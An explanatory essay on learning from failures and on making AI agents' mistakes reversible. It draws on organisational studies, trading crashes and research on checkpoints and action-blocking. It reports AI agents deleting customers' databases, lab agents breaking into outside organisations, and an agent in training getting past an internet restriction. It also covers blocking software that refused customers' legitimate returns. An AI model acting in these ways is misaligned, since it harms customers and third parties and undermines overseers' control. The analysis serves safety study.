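Madsen and Desai found that an organisation's earlier failures reduced the chance that its next launch would fail, while its earlier successes made no detectable difference. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from a failure after a year, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, after three years they would have about 70% of the lessons from failure and 4% of those from success. Madsen and Desai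 concluded that an organisation improves more on its own record after a failure than after a success, not that one that has just failed is safer than one that has just succeeded.

Larger failures also taught more than smaller ones, according to Winnipeg Agilist's *celebrate failure part 1* (2012), a blog post by a software developer who found this result the hardest to accept. It is also a problem for Sitkin's argument for small losses. For example, a piece of insulation broke off during a launch of NASA's space shuttle Atlantis in 2002 and damaged a booster rocket, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to investigate. When insulation broke off Columbia in January 2003, the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. Desai, in University of Colorado Denver's *Business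 School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), attributes the difference to NASA counting the Atlantis flight as a success and the Columbia flight as a failure.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on the usual statistical method, which relates each outcome to the number of earlier successes and failures. It applies the method to simulated datasets in which nobody learns anything, each with 1,000 events and a 1% chance of failure per event. The method should find a statistically significant effect by chance about 5% of the time, but it does so about half the time.

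Grouping the events by how many failures came before them shows part of the reason. A new group starts after every failure, so each group is a run of successes that ends in a failure, except perhaps the last. The failure always comes after the largest number of successes in its group. With this method, successes therefore appear to make failure more likely, and earlier failures tend to appear to make it less likely.

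The critique lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that used this method, but it doesn't rerun their analysis, and their other controls may have reduced the bias. The finding about large failures could have the same bias, because adding up the losses from past failures is much like counting the failures. When the critique instead examines the few operations that follow a failed liver transplant, it finds no direct evidence of learning, and some versions of this analysis link one failure to a higher chance of another.

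If the launch results are right, they carry over only partly to AI vendors. A failed launch is public and expensive, and the organisation usually knows about it within minutes, whereas an AI agent may fail on a customer's computer without the vendor hearing of it. Almost no failed launch can be undone, so the study can't separate the effect of a failure's size from the effect of its permanence. It suggests that AI vendors may learn more from a big, embarrassing failure than from a small one, but it doesn't show whether they would learn as much from a big failure that had been reversed.

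### When people count a near miss as a success

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck didn't. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's mission had succeeded, failed, or narrowly avoided failure. Ratings after a near miss were similar to those after a success and significantly different from those after a failure. Participants held the manager responsible for the result, even though it was partly due to luck.

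In a second set of experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A good outcome can be a sound reason to lower that estimate. Suppose a manager thinks that a deletion has either a 10% or a 50% chance of being permanent, and finds both equally plausible. One successful restore should lower the average estimate from 30% to about 24%, and five in a row should lower it to 12%. Dillon and Tinsley's participants seem to have relaxed without reasoning this way.

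How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but take more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. NASA staff recorded near misses better and made more use of them when leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Columbia flew when staff were reporting few near misses.

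A harm that has been undone isn't quite a near miss. PocketOS's customers had a difficult Saturday, and people at Railway had to find a usable copy of the data, so nobody there could mistake the event for a success. It looks more like a near miss to people further away. A manager at the company that trained the model may hear only that a customer briefly lost a database and has it back. To that manager, the outcome looks much like Atlantis's, and the experiments suggest that such a warning is easy to ignore.

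Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation, healthcare and industry have formal systems for reporting near misses as well as accidents. A similar system for AI agents could count the deletions that customers reversed, so that vendors could see how often the same fault goes unnoticed because their backups undo the damage.

### What engineers do after an outage

Software teams often have to decide whether to fix something that is already working again. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) examines how engineers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, followed up on 477 incidents from 2015 to 2024. Engineers had completed 72.6% of the 810 tasks from these incidents, compared with 61.6% of a random sample of 492 other tasks. Much of the difference arose because the other tasks were more often duplicates or invalid.

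The work was slow, however. Among closed tasks, the median follow-up task stayed open for 68 days, compared with 29 days for other tasks, and a quarter of the follow-up tasks stayed open for more than 447 days. Engineers initially gave nearly a third of follow-up tasks one of the two highest priorities, compared with 12% of other tasks, but a higher priority was not associated with a shorter wait. In the reports, 30% of the proposed actions had no link to a task or code change, so they may never have been carried out.

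An outage usually ends when engineers get the service running again, so these figures show that people can go on fixing a cause after the immediate harm is over. But Wikimedia is a non-profit that publishes its incident reports and gets most of its income from donations, so its engineers may behave differently from a vendor's. Pope and Sillito also don't compare harms that engineers reversed with harms that lasted, or test whether the completed tasks prevented a repeat. They cite earlier research in which organisations felt little urgency to act, partly because they had few serious incidents, and preferred quick measures to dealing with deeper causes.

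### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Two failures in American share trading offer a comparison between a harm that exchanges partly reversed and one that they mostly let stand.

On 6 May 2010, share prices that had already fallen 4% that day dropped another 5–6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official report on this "flash crash", by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, counted over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, including some at a penny a share. The exchanges agreed that evening to cancel these trades but let less extreme ones stand, so an investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price did not get the shares back.

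Regulators acted quickly even though the exchanges had undone the worst trades. Five weeks later, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in any large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. By the end of the year, it had also approved clearer rules about which trades exchanges could cancel, and a ban on "stub quotes", placeholder offers at prices traders never expect anyone to accept. A broader system of price limits followed in 2013, but it caused problems of its own on 24 August 2015, when it halted trading nearly 1,300 times and made some investment funds harder to price.

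The possibility that trades would be reversed also discouraged trading during the crash. According to the official report, some firms stopped partly because they feared that exchanges would cancel one half of a pair of trades and leave them stuck with the other half. The option to undo actions can therefore make people less willing to act in a crisis if they don't know when it will be used.

Knight Capital, a trading firm, got much less help from cancelled trades when its software failed on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth started running by mistake. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of its own and traded over 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, because the rules they had clarified after the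 flash crash gave them little room to cancel more. Knight lost over $460 million.

Several of Knight's large customers immediately sent their orders elsewhere for a time, and within a week investors had taken most of the company in return for a $400 million rescue. A rival, Getco, merged with it in 2013. That October, the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires firms with direct access to exchanges to control the risks of their orders. The SEC had adopted the rule in 2010, but it had not been enough to prevent Knight's loss.

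Knight had already suffered a modest but permanent loss and learned too little from it. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when staff left test data in use after an exercise. The SEC found that Knight corrected that mistake without reviewing its controls more broadly. Before the market opened on the day of the larger failure, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the faulty system, but nobody acted on them.

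| | Flash crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| What exchanges reversed | Trades at least 60% away from earlier prices | Trades in six stocks |
| Who bore the rest | Investors whose less extreme trades stood | Mostly Knight and its shareholders |
| New rules | Trading pauses within five weeks, then price limits and clearer cancellation rules | In 2014, testing and reporting duties for exchanges and other central systems |
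| Pressure on the firm from customers | Spread over the whole market | Immediate |

New rules came much faster after the flash crash, which exchanges had partly reversed, than after Knight's mistake. This contradicts the claim that people never learn from a harm they have undone, but it doesn't show how much reversal matters. The flash crash frightened investors across the whole market, whereas Knight's mistake mainly ruined one firm. The 2014 rules, known as Regulation SCI, also responded to several other failures and didn't cover firms like Knight. The two cases aren't independent, because the response to the flash crash helped determine which of Knight's trades could be cancelled.

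A fairer test would compare firms whose trades on 6 May 2010 were just above the 60% cutoff for cancelling trades with firms whose trades were just below it. Both groups went through the same crash and differ mainly in whether the exchanges undid their trades. If the firms whose trades stood improved their controls more, that would be evidence that lasting losses bring more correction.

### What Replit, Railway and Amazon changed

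Replit responded within days to the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, even though the rollback had worked. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said staff had worked over the weekend to start separating customers' test databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on one could not delete the other. He also promised a mode that would let customers plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

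There is little sign that customers left. Replit reported annualised revenue of $100 million in June 2025, the month before the incident, and $150 million that September. A company growing this fast could lose many customers without its revenue falling, but Lemkin kept building apps with Replit. Replit more likely responded promptly because of his public posts and the fear of losing future customers than because existing ones had left.

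Railway provides a more direct comparison, because another customer had made the same deletion call eleven days before PocketOS's agent did. Railway told that customer the data was gone and did not change how the call worked. Tom's Hardware reported within days that the company, after recovering PocketOS's data, had extended its 48-hour wait to deletions made this way. The harm that Railway undid therefore led to a repair, while the earlier, apparently permanent one had not.

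The obvious explanation is publicity. Crane's post had reached millions of people, while the earlier customer had complained in a support forum. Eleven days is a short time, and Railway may have been planning the change already, but it is hard to argue from these two cases that permanence is what gets a vendor's attention. The repair was also narrow. It protects Railway's customers from a mistaken deletion by any agent, but not customers of other hosts or someone whose agent wipes the tables inside a working database.

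Amazon was in a different position because it lost its own orders. In March 2026 its shopping website had several serious outages in one week, and during one of them millions of customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to engineers' AI-assisted changes. Amazon maintained that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal page.

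Amazon responded by requiring more reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI. It could restore the website but not all of the lost orders, so the failure was only partly reversible. Amazon had lost revenue and could change how its own engineers worked, so it didn't need to wait for customers to leave or sue. The companies that make AI agents often neither bear the loss from a failure nor directly control how the agents are used. The new reviews corrected how Amazon used AI, but there is no reason to think they made the agent itself more accurate.

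### The laboratory incidents of 2026

The largest responses so far followed break-ins by AI developers' own agents. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the non-profit METR, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

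Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. People can remove such software and close the route an agent used, but they can't erase the developer's knowledge of what the agent copied, so these failures are better examples of containment than of reversal.

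For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It had already stopped any internal work on Astra, its unreleased model, that didn't meet stricter security controls. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted hacking tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

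These responses seem large compared with the known lasting damage, perhaps because people treated the break-ins as near-disasters. They could foresee that an agent that attacks one company during a test might attack a hospital next time. If this explanation is right, the correction that follows a failure depends more on the harm people come to expect than on the damage already done.

Customers probably had little to do with it. Axios reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, while other reports had put it at over $40 billion in mid-August. The higher figure comes from unnamed sources, and OpenAI released Astra between the two dates. But if that figure is even roughly right, most customers didn't cut their spending in response to the attack. They were not its victims, and a product that breaks into someone else's computer can still work well for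 the people who pay for it.

Other pressure is easier to identify, though not always to connect with a particular change:

- **Governments.** Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but Axios reported that this had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure can't have caused it.
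- **Staff.** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone.
- **Publicity and rivals.** On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together and committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

OpenAI's first pause came before the Senate investigation and Amodei's essay, so neither can explain it. OpenAI may have acted because it feared lawsuits or stricter laws, or because its staff thought continuing was unsafe. Only the fear of lawsuits would clearly count as market correction. The requirements that followed are mostly voluntary. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

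Later events suggest that the correction was incomplete. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI had resumed its largest run, an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other work with its most capable models that involved tool use, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

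Only the September incident clearly happened after the first repairs. The government websites, like the Australian breach that OpenAI found in its old records, show how much had gone unnoticed before then. Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in on 9 September, but that may also be an old failure, which would be evidence of slow detection rather than a failed repair.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was allowed to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. This is a better sign than the pauses, since OpenAI gave up the product before it had caused any customer a loss. OpenAI says it will resume the paused training once it is confident in its additional safeguards, but it decides when that is and loses money while it waits.

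## Whether recovery can be built into AI agents and kept there

If an agent might do lasting harm, its vendor can try to make the agent's mistakes easier to undo instead of shelving it. This is the natural strategy for people who think failures must be recoverable. It works best if agents seldom take permanent actions, because people then have time to check the few that they do take.

The best evidence on how often agents take permanent actions is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its Claude models. A tool call is an agent's request to a program, for example to read a file or send an email. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Of all the calls, 73% appeared to involve a person, and 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

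Claude made these classifications because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the data. Where staff could check, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes recorded a person where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls came from software development, where people often keep old versions of their files, so the share of permanent actions may be higher in other work.

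### What 0.8% means for a long task

If each call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that a task of n calls includes at least one irreversible call is:

1 − 0.992^n

If calls were independent, the chance that a task includes at least one irreversible call would be 8% for 10 calls, 55% for 100 and 98% for 500. But they probably aren't independent. An agent that answers customers may send an email every few calls, while one that writes code may edit files all day without doing anything permanent. If irreversible calls cluster in this way, fewer than 55% of tasks with 100 calls include one, but those that do often include several.

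The share of calls that are irreversible doesn't measure how much they could cost. Suppose the bakery chain's agent makes 1,000 calls, of which eight are irreversible. If all eight are emails in which a mistake would cost $10, the chain can lose $80. If seven are such emails and the eighth is a $50,000 wire transfer, it can lose $50,070. The other 992 calls might also include the deletion of every order record, which is reversible only because the chain has a backup. Anthropic had Claude score risk separately, from 1 to 10, but then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions, so one enormous payment would barely affect its group's average.

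### Saving, reversing, delaying and asking

One way to make an agent's mistakes reversible is to save checkpoints, which are copies of its work at different moments. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's files and conversation each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

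Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks they adapted from existing benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks without AgentRewind and 87.8% with it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an established test, the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. They also let the agent continue 50 failed runs from the same point, and it completed 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without.

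Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the system restored the conversation but left the files as they were, the agent completed only 43.9% of the tasks, probably because it then worked in a damaged folder while its conversation described a clean one.

The tests made recovery easier than it would be for a bakery. After each failed attempt, the test software reported which requirement the agent had missed, whereas an agent that sends a customer the wrong price may get no feedback. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder and can't undo emails or payments. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a similar system for an agent's long-term memory, and it also leaves outside services unchanged.

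Rewinding can even make an agent repeat an outside action. If the agent pays a $300 invoice and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, it may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that guards against this by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects.

Another method is to pair each step with a compensating action that offsets it. Database designers have used this approach since the 1980s, and *POLAR* describes two versions of it for AI agents. In one, the system prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work, and runs them in reverse order if the plan fails. Suppose the bakery's agent opens an account with a new mill and orders flour through it, and then the plan fails. The agent should cancel the order before it closes the account, because it might not be able to cancel the order afterwards.

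*Revisable by Design* applies compensating actions when a user changes their mind during a task. The agent finds the earliest step that conflicts with the new instructions, keeps everything before it and undoes the rest. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting again and wasted about one-fifteenth as many completed steps. But the printed algorithm undoes the steps in their original order, which would fail in the flour example.

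Delaying an action can make it reversible for a while. If an email waits in the outbox for ten minutes, a manager can cancel it before anyone reads it, which restores the earlier state exactly. The agent can also leave permanent steps until last. It might draft 40 emails to customers and send them only when it has finished everything else, so that it can fix a mistake it discovers halfway through before any email goes out. The disadvantage is that customers have to wait.

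Finally, an agent can ask a person for approval before it does anything permanent. This works only if someone knows in advance which actions are permanent.

### Sorting actions before they happen

Waghmare and Sufi's preprint, dated November 2026, sorts actions into five classes and suggests a rule for each. The examples here are from the bakery chain.

| Class | What it means | Example | Suggested rule |
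|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Reading a price list | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can come back exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the owner |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Booking a van that the chain can cancel for a fee | Ask, or keep to an agreed budget |
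| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can open the order records | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can take back the effect or make up for it | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Never act without a person's permission |

R1 covers only actions that meet the three requirements for exact restoration: there is a full record, there is authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. If the software doesn't recognise a tool, it treats it as R4.

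Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with help from AI, and put 115 of them (21%) in R4. That share is much larger than Anthropic's 0.8%, partly because Anthropic counted calls instead of tools, and an agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends. The definitions also differ, so neither number can be used to check the other.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were more cautious for 67 and less cautious for six. Sufi agreed with 30 of the 34 R4 labels in the sample, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels. This is a problem for relying on recovery, because R1 contains the changes that an agent is supposed to make without asking.

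The review doesn't show which labels are right. An AI system proposed 139 of the ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches. Many of the disagreements came from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change. Still, a co-author of the classes disagreed with the draft often enough that a business should test an R1 label on its own systems before trusting it.

In Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests, restoring the earlier state destroyed later work in databases and program code as well as in text files. In one test, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but also deleted the new row. In Git, a program that tracks versions of code, an undo command removed a colleague's newer change from the history and left the agent's change in place. The researchers prevented both losses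 by checking for later changes first and leaving the decision to a person if there were any.

Nobody has yet measured whether the classes reduce harm in real use. Both researchers work for Two Much Labs, which publishes the classification software, so they stand to gain if other developers adopt it. But they also report several results that count against it.

### POLAR's score and the price of refusing

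*POLAR* uses a score from 0 to 1 instead of classes. People first write down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before the agent changes anything, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change, and scores each step. An exact reversal scores up to 1, a remedy that loses something scores less, and an effect with no remedy scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

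For example, a plan whose steps score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81 gets 0.81 overall and goes ahead. If the agent adds an email to an outsider, the score drops to 0 and the software blocks the plan. Because the plan gets its lowest step score, many harmless steps can't offset a permanent one. But a plan with a hundred steps that each score 0.81 also gets 0.81, even though the small losses may add up to a large one. The score doesn't measure magnitude either, so cancelling a $50 booking can score the same as cancelling a $50,000 one.

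The researchers tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task reward improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but fell for the two strongest. For the shop, one strong model's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213, plausibly because the software often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want.

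These rewards measure how well the agent did its task, not how much harm the software prevented. It is also unclear whether scoring reversibility helped, because a cruder version for the airline that blocked nearly every change improved the reward by 0.087, while the full version improved it by 0.080 in the same set of tests.

Vendors have a stronger commercial reason to adopt checkpoints than blocking. Checkpoints helped agents finish their work, so vendors might add them even if they cared nothing about safety. Blocking often stopped agents from finishing. Zhuang and colleagues also had a safety model reject risky actions, and GPT-5.4 did much worse than with no protection, although a smaller model did about the same. Competition could give customers good recovery for files but little protection from permanent mistakes, unless enough customers have suffered such mistakes to ask for that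 protection.

### Effects outside the agent's own system

Research on agents has paid little attention to undoing their effects on other people. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works, mostly about agents that keep information from one task to the next, and finds a way to roll anything back in only 27 of them (6%). Those 27 include works on correcting the agent's own stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues don't count these three abilities separately, but they say the last is rarer still.

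They also explain why correcting an agent's memory isn't enough. Suppose a fraudster gets the bakery's agent to store a false account number for the mill. The manager can correct the number in a minute, but the agent may already have used it for six payments. To find them, she needs a record that links each payment to the stored number it relied on, which few of the systems in the survey would give her.

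Defenders of recoverability can reply that the ability to undo an action doesn't have to come from the agent. Banks, card networks and hosting companies already provide it, and PocketOS got its database back from its host. A business can give its agent a credit card instead of access to wire transfers. *Revisable by Design* supports this approach, arguing that a better planner can't unsend an email, so the only way to avoid the consequences of a permanent action is to redesign the tools or postpone the action. This reply is convincing for payments and deletions, but not for disclosures, which stay permanent whichever email service the agent uses.

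### When people stop checking

People may also switch the protection off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action by default, but users can approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of their sessions, and people with 750 sessions in over 40%. Some may have taken a while to change a setting that never suited them. In a separate analysis of tool calls, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% of calls for complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

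Anthropic replies that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent. They interrupt it in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they watch it and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says the same figures show that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in the more reassuring reading, though it acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. An interruption can stop a long job that is going badly, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent.

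It would be better for agents to ask for approval only before irreversible actions. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each request, checking 1,000 calls takes more than eight hours, but checking only the eight irreversible ones takes four minutes. People might keep checking that few requests carefully for years.

Permanent actions are so rare that even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, eight of them permanent. If the classifier catches all eight but also flags 2% of the other 992, the person gets 28 approval requests, 20 of them unnecessary, and may learn to approve them without reading. Waghmare and Sufi applied their own rules, which also require approval for compensable actions, to recordings of agents at work. Of 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request.

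### Harmless steps with a permanent result

Harmless actions can combine to cause harm, which a check for permanent actions can miss. Reading a customer's home address changes nothing, and neither, usually, does opening a web page. But if the agent puts the home address in the URL it requests, whoever runs the site receives it. Anthropic judged each call separately in its study, so its 0.8% figure may leave out this kind of harm.

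The order of the steps can matter too. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover work that coworkers have lost. The lost work survives only in fragments that are no longer part of any version of the project. The agent can do both jobs if it recovers the work first, but clearing out the old history first destroys the work permanently.

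Software can catch some combinations by tracking what the agent has already done. Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the recipient is on an approved list. They applied this rule to 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have required approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that requires approval before any change would have done so for 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the data rule would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

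The result is encouraging but narrow. All 11 extra catches came from treating requests for web pages as possible leaks. The recordings covered only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody tested how agents or attackers would respond to the rule. It is also designed to catch leaks, so it wouldn't stop an agent from clearing out the history too early. Software that monitors one agent also can't detect that a thousand bakeries have each dismissed their last clerk.

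### When a mistake comes to light too late

Most ways of undoing a mistake expire, as backups and card disputes do. If mistakes are equally likely at any time, and each check finds every mistake since the last one, the share that people find in time is the undo window divided by the time between checks, up to a maximum of 100%:

| Undo window | Daily check | Weekly check | Check every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
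| 1 hour | 4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 2 days | 100% | 29% | 7% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A one-hour delay on outgoing emails is therefore almost useless if the manager checks them only once a week. Real checks also miss some problems, so these figures are upper limits.

One response is to check more often when something looks wrong. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, have a second language model review the agent's work during the task. The agent can ask for a review, but the system also schedules reviews in case the agent doesn't notice its own mistake. After each review that lets the agent continue, the reviewer gives an urgency u between 0 and 1, and the number of steps before the next review is:

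shortest interval + (1 − u) × (longest interval − shortest interval)

If the shortest interval is 5 steps and the longest is 25, the next review comes after 21 steps at an urgency of 0.2 and after 7 steps at an urgency of 0.9. If the reviewer decides the agent has gone wrong, the system returns to the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the problem, which saves as much good work as possible. The whole method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. But it works only while the task is running, so it can't help with a mistake that a customer reports a month later.

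Defenders can also propose that the undo window depend on detection, so that a host keeps deleted data until the owner has reviewed the deletion instead of erasing it after 48 hours. The agent must not be able to confirm the review itself, or it could approve its own mistake. Under this rule, a manager who returns from a month's holiday can still restore the data, though keeping it takes up some storage space.

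But old copies are also a risk, because a thief can steal them. In the task with the leaked passwords, a checkpoint from before the clean-up would save the colleagues' work but also keep the passwords the agent was supposed to remove. People sometimes want a deletion to be permanent, for example when a customer asks a company to erase her medical details. Ding and colleagues argue that such a deletion should reach every copy and summary made from the original, whereas a good backup preserves old copies.

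A business can partly avoid this conflict by keeping different data for different lengths of time. The bakery chain might keep old order records for a year but deleted home addresses for only thirty days. It would then have to check for wrongly deleted addresses at least once a month, but could check the orders just once a year.
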